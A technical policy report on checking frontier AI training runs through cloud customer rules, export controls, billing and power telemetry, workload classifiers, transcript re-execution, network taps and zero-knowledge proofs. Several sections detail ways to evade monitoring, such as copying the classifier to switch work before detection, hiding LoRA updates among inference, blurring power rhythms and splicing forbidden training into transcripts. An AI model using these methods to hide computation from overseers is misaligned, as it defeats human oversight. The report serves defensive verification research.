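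For in-house runs, the authority could receive the declaration directly and require the company to put someone outside its AI division in charge of access. That person would still answer to the same chief executive, so for the largest runs an outside auditor or a resident inspector would be much better.

### The American rule on cloud customers

The American rules began as a measure against hackers, who rented US servers and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Commenters reported that cloud companies had no standard practice for checking identity and normally asked for an email address and a way to pay. Some predicted that the rule would fail because malicious actors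 know how to get past identity checks.

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 added AI training to the cloud-service rules called for by an earlier order. On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a proposal covering both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A cloud company would have had to report any foreign person who used its service to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. At a minimum, the report would have had to identify the foreign person and disclose the training run. American providers would also have had to pass on reports from their foreign resellers and cut off any reseller that did not supply them.

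According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), the provider would have had to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. Being aware that such a transaction was highly probable would have counted as knowledge, so a provider could not have protected itself by declining to ask. If the 15 days started on the first day of the imagined run, a sixth of the training would be over by the time the report was due.

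The proposal had two large gaps as a template for a checkpoint. It left the technical definition of a covered model to later rules. It also placed no further duties on a provider once the provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, which excluded most of the leading US developers.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the legal basis for the training reports. The older order, Executive Order 13984, remains in place, and an official notice of March 2026 on govinfo, the US government's document archive, still lists it among the measures presidents have taken against foreign cyberattacks. In March 2025, AGORA still classed the rule as proposed, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version since. The department could probably revive the identity checks under the older order, but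 the training reports would need a new legal basis.

### Renting chips from abroad

The US government has since focused on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. US export law was written for shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

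The *Remote Access Security Act*, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of US-regulated chips over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill does not limit this power to chips abroad, so it could also cover a foreign company renting a cluster in Virginia. The department could require a license before access begins, though the bill does not itself require anyone to declare a training run.

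The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

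In mid-November, the Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It was due to take effect on publication, scheduled for November 19. Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Officials decide applications case by case. Data centers that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a license.

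The rule applies at a much smaller scale than the thresholds for frontier models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. In 90 days at 34% utilization, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold. The rule counts data centers together if they operate as a single system, so providers cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

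The BIS rule on remote access to advanced computing is closer to a checkpoint than anything else in recent US law. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of a data center's know-your-customer checks, including those on who owns its customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so an operator that later starts serving a restricted customer above the limit needs permission too.

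Even so, the license depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power it can use. The rule makes an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exporter then vouches for a purpose that the data center may be unable to verify. A declaration made at a checkpoint would have the same weakness.

The rule may also be legally vulnerable. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the Commerce Department has the authority for all of it, since the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed a new law. Separately, Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which cites CNBC.

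### Rules outside the United States

The EU's AI Act requires the developer to give notice, but the deadline is two weeks, so training can begin before the notice arrives. The act does not require cloud companies to ask for the notice before renting out chips. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, sets risk-management duties for AI systems at or above 10^26 operations, and the government will phase in enforcement from 2027. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed China and the United Kingdom among the jurisdictions trying to introduce new reporting requirements for AI firms and compute providers.

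Cloud companies in Europe already have other duties as intermediaries, such as detecting and reporting child abuse material. A European checkpoint would also have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, because the birth dates and nationalities of beneficial owners are personal data. Defending against training runs split across providers requires pooling those records, which would need a clear legal basis.

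## Watching a run through billing, power and network data

Once the cloud company switches on the 30,000 chips, it can measure fairly well how much computing the customer does. It is harder to tell what the computing is for, especially if the customer wants to hide it. Researchers published the first serious tests against disguised training in 2026, and all of them were much smaller than a frontier run.

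### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what they already collect. The table follows their findings.

| Type of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Chips rented, hours used | Yes | Almost impossible |
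| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between computers | Yes, to keep the service running | Only by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Data from each computer | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some providers do | Only by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | The provider has nothing to check |

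Billing records are the most reliable evidence because they come from the provider's own systems. A customer that uses 30,000 chips cannot make the bill show 3,000. Power and network readings are a little weaker. The customer can't edit them, but it can change them by altering the job, for example by pausing training at random moments, which leaves expensive chips idle.

Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can help show whether machines elsewhere are taking part in the run. Two sites training one model have to exchange large updates repeatedly, whereas a chatbot mostly exchanges text with its users.

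If the developer being observed owns the site, it keeps all these records and could alter them. An authority would want at least one instrument of its own there, and a power meter is the most developed option.

### Counting the compute

Heim and colleagues describe two methods of compute accounting, which means estimating how much compute a customer has used. The theoretical method is the familiar hardware calculation, with an assumed utilization. At full utilization, the imagined run would reach 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit format.

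The empirical method measures utilization instead of assuming it. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and a provider that can read these counters can add up the counts across the cluster. If the chips averaged 35% of their peak speed, the customer used about 8.1 × 10^25 operations. A provider that cannot read the counters can make a rougher estimate from memory traffic, network traffic or power use.

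Either total is an upper limit on the compute used by any single run at that provider, because no job can use more than all the customer's jobs combined. This holds whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones or spent half the time answering users' questions, so accounting is useful even when the provider doesn't know what the jobs were. If the total is below the threshold, the provider can clear the customer without looking further, unless the customer is also using chips somewhere else.

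A strict upper limit on a run's computation has to assume the fastest number format the chips support. For the imagined run that is 8-bit, which doubles the limit to 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A provider that assumed 16-bit arithmetic could clear a customer who had crossed the threshold.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how accounting for chip use could rule out a hidden run. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s, which provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the verifier confirms that 90 million of them went to inference. The remaining 18 million could supply at most 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format, too few for a 10^26 run. In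 8-bit format they could supply up to 1.3 × 10^26, but reaching 10^26 would require running the chips at almost 80% of their peak speed, about twice the usual utilization. The conclusion depends on confirming the 90 million hours, which may require re-executing some of the work.

### From size filters to classifiers

Workload classification means inferring from technical data what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues suggest a process that starts with size and uses more complicated methods only on the jobs that remain:

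1. The provider lists the clusters it rents out that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. It can ignore jobs on anything smaller.
2. It runs jobs of known types on those clusters and records their power draw, network traffic and chip utilization.
3. It uses these examples to write simple rules or to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new ones.
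4. It asks each customer on a listed cluster to declare what the job is.
5. It applies the rules or the classifier to the live job and compares the result with the declaration. If they disagree, or the classifier is unsure, a person investigates.

Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips should communicate with each other in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A service that answers users' questions should show more variation, because demand rises and falls during the day, and more outgoing traffic, because every answer is sent out of the data center. If a customer with 30,000 chips has declared inference, but the chips are just as busy at four in the morning as during the day and send almost nothing out, the provider has good reason to ask who is using the model.

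A mismatch can have an innocent explanation. For example, the customer might be using the model to process millions of documents overnight, which is steady work with no users waiting. The customer should therefore be asked about a mismatch before anyone reports it.

### How well the classifiers work

The best-known result on workload classification is 95% accuracy, which later papers have misdescribed. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 jobs that they had run and labeled on a research cluster of Nvidia V100 chips. The jobs trained ten kinds of neural network in 26 variants. The challenge was to use readings such as chip temperature, memory use and power draw to identify which network each job was training.

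In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) reached more than 95% accuracy by summarizing each recording in full, but at most 90% with short extracts. Their test may have been too easy. They appear to have divided the data by chip recording instead of by job, so recordings from one job could be in both the training and test sets.

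All 3,430 jobs were AI training, so this result can't be 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, as Ansari describes it. A program that always answered "AI training" would have scored 100%. Weiss's and Tang's groups showed that a chip's physical readings contain a lot of information about its work, but they did not test whether a classifier could tell training from inference, or what would happen if somebody tried to fool it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed classification that resists such attempts as unsolved.

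Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a test much closer to what a checkpoint needs. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier used nine readings that the chips already produce, taken once a second. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of non-training work.

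Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier. One trick was to run a copy of it during training and switch to other work whenever the copy's estimated probability that the workload was training reached 30%. Such tricks escaped the existing classifier up to 94% of the time.

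After retraining, the classifier detected every trick it had been trained on, but only 43% to 87% of the runs that used a new trick from the last round. A regulator should therefore keep its classifier secret and assume it will eventually leak.

The defender may have some advantage because adjusting the weights makes training use roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. A developer can spread out that energy or mix it with other work, but cannot avoid using it. The classifier also caught at least 99.6% of disguises that used several chips together, which did worse than single-chip disguises. However, no machine in the study had more than eight chips, and the imagined run has 30,000.

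### Measuring power from outside the machine

Readings from a chip are only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. A cloud customer normally doesn't control that software, but the owner of the machine does. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent the readings, or replay those of a permitted job while running a hidden one. A better classifier wouldn't fix this. Rahman and Tajdari agree that their method needs tamper-resistant hardware when the operator is the suspect.

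Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work for five seconds at a time. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

They then tried four disguises. The hardest one to detect trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and hid the brief weight updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught between 48% and 88% of these recordings when it had not been trained on this disguise. Adding a rule to detect the short dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and model.

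Putting a probe on each of 30,000 chips would be a large project, so metering the building's power supply is more attractive. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since reported one, but only for simulated data centers.

Their method depends on the rhythm of training. The chips calculate together, which draws a lot of power, and then exchange results, which draws less. They repeat this about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same pace. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. A real run's rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the researchers borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a drifting tone.

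In the simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only modest equipment. A meter that took two readings a second was good enough, but one that took a single reading a second detected only a third of the runs.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight disguises, and only one worked well. The operator varied how much work the chips did between exchanges, which blurred the rhythm and hid the run in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. The method still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also required 93% more compute to train an equally good model. At that rate, the imagined 90-day run would take 174 days on the same chips. Hiding the run from the power meter would therefore make it nearly twice as large in the billing records, which is a good reason to use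 both power and billing data. But the 93% estimate comes from a model with 30 million weights, and nobody knows whether it holds for models thousands of times larger.

A meter of this kind detects a rhythm in power use, but processing documents in large batches could produce a rhythm similar to that of training, and so can the chips' power-management system. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth it out completely. Data centers may install batteries for legitimate reasons, because large swings in power strain the electricity grid. The authority could respond by placing its meter between the batteries and the chips.

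Power is a much poorer guide to the amount of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the energy used per operation on Nvidia A100s varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the number format. An operator can exploit this by doing its declared work with as little energy as possible and using the energy it saves for hidden work.

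In the worst case calculated, the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity, and hidden work in a faster format fills the remaining time. The hidden work then amounts to 1.16 times what the whole machine could have done in the declared format, so the power reading rules out nothing that the machine is physically able to do. This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity. The limit falls to about 6% under the most favorable conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work and measure its energy use.

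Scher and Thiergart, who assume that the opponent is a state, think it will probably be difficult to classify jobs from measures such as power. Newer experiments are more encouraging, but they come from single chips, small machines and simulations. Scale could help the verifier, because the rhythmic signal from a synchronized run grows in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. Only measurements at a real data center can settle the question. Kimpson and colleagues plan to make some but do not yet have the equipment.

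### Why a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms

Most alarms from even an accurate classifier can be false, because covered runs are rare. Suppose that cloud companies host 10,000 large jobs in a year, and 20 of them are training runs covered by the rule. A classifier that flags 95% of the covered runs and correctly clears 95% of the other jobs will find 19 of the 20 runs. It will also flag 499 of the other 9,980 jobs, so only about one alarm in 27 will be correct.

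Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would improve this to about 20 true alarms and 305 false ones. Their classifier is also meant to detect training of any size, so it would correctly flag many small runs that the rule doesn't cover. Heim and colleagues raised this sort of problem when they warned that a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

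The simplest remedy is to check size first. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 jobs used enough chips for long enough to reach the threshold, and developers declared 18 of the 20 covered runs. The provider can set aside the small jobs and the declared runs before it looks for anything suspicious.

| Jobs the classifier examines | Number of jobs | Covered runs among them | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms |
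|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large jobs | 10,000 | 20 | 19 | 499 |
| Only those big enough to reach the threshold | 200 | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Only those that are also not declared as covered runs | 182 | 2 | 1.9 | 9 |

The size filter removes 490 false alarms and loses no covered runs, as long as nobody has split a run among several providers. Declarations then cut the alarms to about 11 a year, few enough for people to investigate each one. Most of these alarms are still false, so the provider should not cut off a customer because of an alarm alone.

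The last row is probably too optimistic about the two undeclared runs. A developer who doesn't declare a run is also likely to disguise it. If the classifier catches only 43% of disguised runs, the low end of Rahman and Tajdari's range for new tricks, it will find fewer than one of the two on average and still raise nine false alarms. A classifier's average accuracy over all jobs is therefore a poor measure of its value to an authority, which mostly needs to catch the few developers who are trying to deceive it.

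Continuous monitoring also creates more chances for false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every five minutes (288 times a day), would raise about three false alarms a day at every innocent site. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues add up the evidence over time and raise an alarm only when the total is very unlikely for a site doing no large-scale training. In their simulations, this gave roughly one false alarm per thousand innocent sites after a full day.

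### Reinforcement learning blurs the categories

Reinforcement learning involves both training and inference, unlike the jobs discussed so far, because the model learns from attempts that it generates by inference. After each update, the chips that generate the attempts receive the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, as the technical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that put generation at roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of each cycle. In the paper's own smaller tests, generation took 49% to 58%. Developers generate attempts with the same software they use to serve the public. A classifier that examined five seconds of a reinforcement learning job would usually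 detect the inference under way but miss that it was part of training.

Developers can also generate attempts and update weights at the same time on different chips. If 85% of the chips in the imagined run generated attempts, 25,500 of them would run only inference. A provider that counted only the chips it classified as training would record about 1.4 × 10^25 operations instead of 9 × 10^25. The provider should count all the chips that contribute to the run, but it can't tell from chip readings alone whether somebody will later use a model's answers to train it.

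The building's power meter would probably be less useful for reinforcement learning too. Kimpson and colleagues looked for a cycle that repeats about once a second, and did not test training that lacks this rhythm. A cycle of reinforcement learning can last as long as its slowest attempt, and the chips generating attempts don't work in step.

Network traffic may be a better clue. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry text, so each group can still run a model that answers questions, but the groups cannot exchange the large updates needed to train a model together.

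Reinforcement learning would get around part of this limit, because the attempts are only text. But the developer still has to send new weights to every group after an update, which is a terabyte each time for a model with 500 billion parameters in 16-bit format. An ordinary inference service doesn't need to reload its model every few minutes, so repeated transfers of that size would be suspicious. A developer who used LoRA could send far less, since only the small set of added weights would change.

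## Proving that the run was the one declared

Suppose the developer declares that its 90-day run will train a 500-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then adds thousands of virology papers that the rule forbids. The cloud company's records will look the same with or without the papers, because the chips do the same arithmetic whatever the text is about.

To check a declaration's content, a verifier needs evidence that ties the finished model to a particular computation. Baker and colleagues split this into two requirements. The declaration must be faithful, meaning that the declared computation produces the recorded result. It must also be unique, meaning that the developer could not feasibly have produced a faithful declaration without running the declared computation. Without uniqueness, a developer might train on forbidden data and then construct an innocent-looking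 computation that produces the same result.

Most methods of proof rely on hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing one word of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same one. A developer that hands over the hash of its training data therefore commits itself to that data without revealing it, which engineers call a cryptographic commitment.

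### Re-running parts of the training

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights. In the first step of Shavit's 2023 design, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments, copy its piece of the weights to storage and record that piece's hash. In Shavit's worked example, this happens about once every ten days per chip. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand.

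The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and full weight snapshots saved at intervals. Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that accounts for them. The developer would struggle to produce a false transcript that accounts for a logged piece of the weights, because each piece contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on all the training before it.

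The verifier then reruns parts of the training recorded in the transcript. It loads one full snapshot, trains on the recorded data for that segment, and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the developer left the virology papers out of the transcript, the recomputed weights should not match the snapshots for the segments that used them.

Partial re-running takes place in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript, and later brings the data itself to the cluster. The verifier learns whether the re-run segments matched and whether the run followed the agreed rules, but never sees the data or the weights. Scher and Thiergart note that this method can verify practically any property of a training run, because the cluster receives the whole transcript.

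Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and used 30,000 of them for one run. Over 30 days, about 95% of those 30,000 would log at least one snapshot, so a chip picked at random from all 100,000 has a 28.5% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting seven random chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds evidence. But snapshots from before the run crossed the threshold prove nothing, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, unless the verifier sets a lower target.

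Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide could catch training runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, so the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would require about 470.

The verifier has to trust the firmware, the cluster and the list of chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimate that it needs one to five years of work. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The firmware must also identify which part of a chip's memory holds the weights, and it has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until somebody solves that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging,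 and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments in a transcript is false, and the verifier re-executes n segments chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the segments are false, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, and the developer goes undetected only if every check does. When 5% of the segments are false, 59 checks have a 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%, chance of catching the developer. Reaching the same probability takes about 300 checks if 1% of the segments are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

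The formula does not depend on the total number of segments, so dividing the run more finely reduces the compute needed for checking. Suppose the developer divides the imagined run into 1,000 segments of a little over two hours each. Re-executing 59 of them takes 5.9% of the original compute, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s more than five months. With 10,000 segments, re-executing 59 would take 16 days, but the developer would have to store 10,000 snapshots. At a terabyte each, the weights alone would fill 10 petabytes, and the training software's running averages usually take up more space.

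The 95% figure depends on three assumptions. The first is that the developer commits to the whole transcript before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. The second is that every false segment fails when the verifier re-executes it. If re-execution catches only half of the false segments, 59 checks have a 78% chance of detecting the cheating. The third is that at least 5% of the segments are false, and a careful cheat would falsify fewer.

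A developer could pause the declared run, train on forbidden data for ten days, and then continue the declared run from the altered weights. In the transcript, it would omit the ten days and present the snapshots from before and after them as consecutive. Only one segment would be false, and if there are 1,000 segments, 59 random checks have about a 6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues call joining pieces from different runs "glue-ing" and want the rules for valid transcripts to exclude it.

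Re-execution therefore works much better alongside other evidence. The billing records would show ten days of work missing from the transcript, and the chips would have logged snapshots inconsistent with it. The verifier could also start by checking the segments in which the weights changed most.

### Why an honest run may not repeat exactly

Even an honest developer may be unable to reproduce its own run exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Chips working together do not always add their results in the same order, and the small differences grow as training continues.

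Shavit would accept a segment if the recomputed weights came within a set distance of the recorded ones. This distance is hard to choose, because honest developers would fail if it were too small and dishonest ones could hide changes if it were too large. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking companies hired to train other people's models, uses a margin based on experiments. The model's owner publishes the task and the margin in advance, the company commits to a record of its training, and a committee replays random parts. The company is paid only if every replayed part falls within the margin. A checkpoint could use this approach, but a frontier developer would not publish its data and methods as the owner does in *OVIG*.

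The alternative is to force the chips to add everything in a fixed order, which slows them down. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), measured the slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s. Training took 1.6% longer with text sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with sequences of 8,192. Frontier developers also split individual layers of a model among chips, and the settings that gave exact results reduced the bandwidth for that communication by 64% to 89%. The researchers expect custom software to recover most of the loss, but they have not built it.

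Exact repetition also makes hardware faults easier to notice. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error (a wrong number that a chip produces without warning) per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, the imagined run of 64.8 million chip-hours would contain between about 650 and 6,500 silent errors. If they fell at random among 10,000 segments, between 6% and 48% of the segments would contain at least one and could fail an exact comparison. Such an error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so finding the cause of a failed check would take further investigation.

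### Forged transcripts

Shavit leaves one central problem unsolved: how to stop a developer from forging a transcript that passes. Re-executing random segments comes from earlier work on "proof of learning", which lets developers prove that they own a model, but researchers later found ways to fool the original tests. Forgery is harder to prevent at a checkpoint, because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than training originally cost to disguise it.

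Shavit suggests several partial defenses. A developer could keep a long run below the threshold by reporting it as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Requiring each run to begin from random weights generated by a short, declared seed would prevent this, although developers who build on an existing model would need an exception that counts the earlier compute. The developer could also commit to its settings and data order before training starts, when it cannot know which weights the chips will log. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist before training starts. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger does not know every test a transcript must pass.

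In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a similar working system, built to let researchers check one another's claims without repeating whole training runs. After every update, the software records fingerprints of the weights, the training software's internal state and the data, and adds them to a chain of hashes that nobody can edit unnoticed. It also replays randomly chosen updates. A change to the weights that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights at once, which makes a replay more likely to catch it. Anyone checking the record can ask whether the trainer used a particular piece of data.

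Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If the same slowdown applied to the imagined run, it would take up to 107 days instead of 90, but its model is 250 times the size of the largest they tested.

The recording software runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption is reasonable for researchers competing for a place on a leaderboard, and perhaps for a company that would face prosecution if caught tampering. Scrambling is far too weak a protection against a state with skilled hackers and complete control of the building.

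### Recording what enters and leaves

Rival states may be unable to trust any instrument inside a chip. Engineers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without altering its layout, by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. For three decades, arms control researchers have tried to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and they have succeeded only with very simple devices.

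Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, draws on both examples and puts the instruments outside the chips. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is a design, and nobody has built the whole system. It would work as follows:

1. A glass splitter copies the light in each fiber-optic cable that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. A simple device with fixed circuits, called a network tap, hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
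2. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to regenerate it, and writes a list of what each part contains. It also recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. At any later time, the verifier challenges the operator to account for a random selection of hashes.
4. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside its own building. There are at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it followed the rules.
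5. The machines compare their conclusions and release a result only if they agree. If they find no problem, the verifier may learn nothing except which hashes passed.

Repeating a large computation takes fast AI chips, which the verifier may not trust either. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer gives those chips the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so that a sabotaged chip can't simply copy it. The trusted computer then compares the chips' result with the claimed answer.

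Several of the parts needed to verify a declared run already exist. Network taps are ordinary commercial products, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record trading traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Another group built a small trusted device that checks a processor's calculations before releasing its output. Cankaya has repeated a 4-billion-parameter model's inference exactly, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding. But nobody has built the tamper-resistant version of the traffic filter that a treaty would probably need, and engineers are still testing whether simple splitters work on the fastest links.

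The design also suits inference better than training. Taps around a few hundred chips running inference need to handle little more than text and the occasional file. For training, the verifier must either tap the very fast internal links that carry updates between chips, probably by sampling them, or put the taps around the whole cluster, which in the imagined run means all 30,000 chips. Those outer taps would record the training data going in and any snapshots coming out, but not the steps between them, so the verifier would still have to re-execute segments of the training. However, the developer could no longer rewrite the record of what it had fed in.

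The taps are useless if the operator can bypass them, so the design needs guards, inspections, and sensors or jammers to counter hidden radio signals and signals sent along power cables. Cankaya does not estimate the total cost but wants it to be below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Because the equipment can be added to existing data centers, Cankaya aims to install it in weeks or months.

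### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it trained a model as declared. The verifier could check the proof on a laptop without seeing the model, and neither side would need a trusted cluster.

The difficulty is the amount of computing these proofs require. One earlier system took about an hour to prove a single output from a model with 81 million parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Training adds a backward calculation and a weight update at each of thousands or millions of steps. The most anyone has proved of a large language model's training is one small batch of LoRA fine-tuning, rather than full training, on a 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 250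 seconds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving training with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

Their June 2026 paper proposes a way around this but does not use it to prove a training run of any size. The 7-billion-parameter test described earlier measured only the cost of making training repeatable. They estimate that the whole scheme would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

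Proving only random samples of the computation reduces the work. Before training, the developer commits to its method, starting weights and data. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, while network taps independently hash the messages between servers. Once these records are final, the auditor picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it. The developer re-runs that step on its own chips and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed ones. By the same sampling formula as before, if 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random has a 10^-20 chance of missing all the wrong ones.

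Proving one full step in this way would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for the training. They suggest proving ten full steps and making about 10,600 smaller checks, for a total of $326,000. Proving only those ten steps would have a 40% chance of catching a developer that cheated on 5% of the steps, so the scheme depends heavily on the smaller checks.

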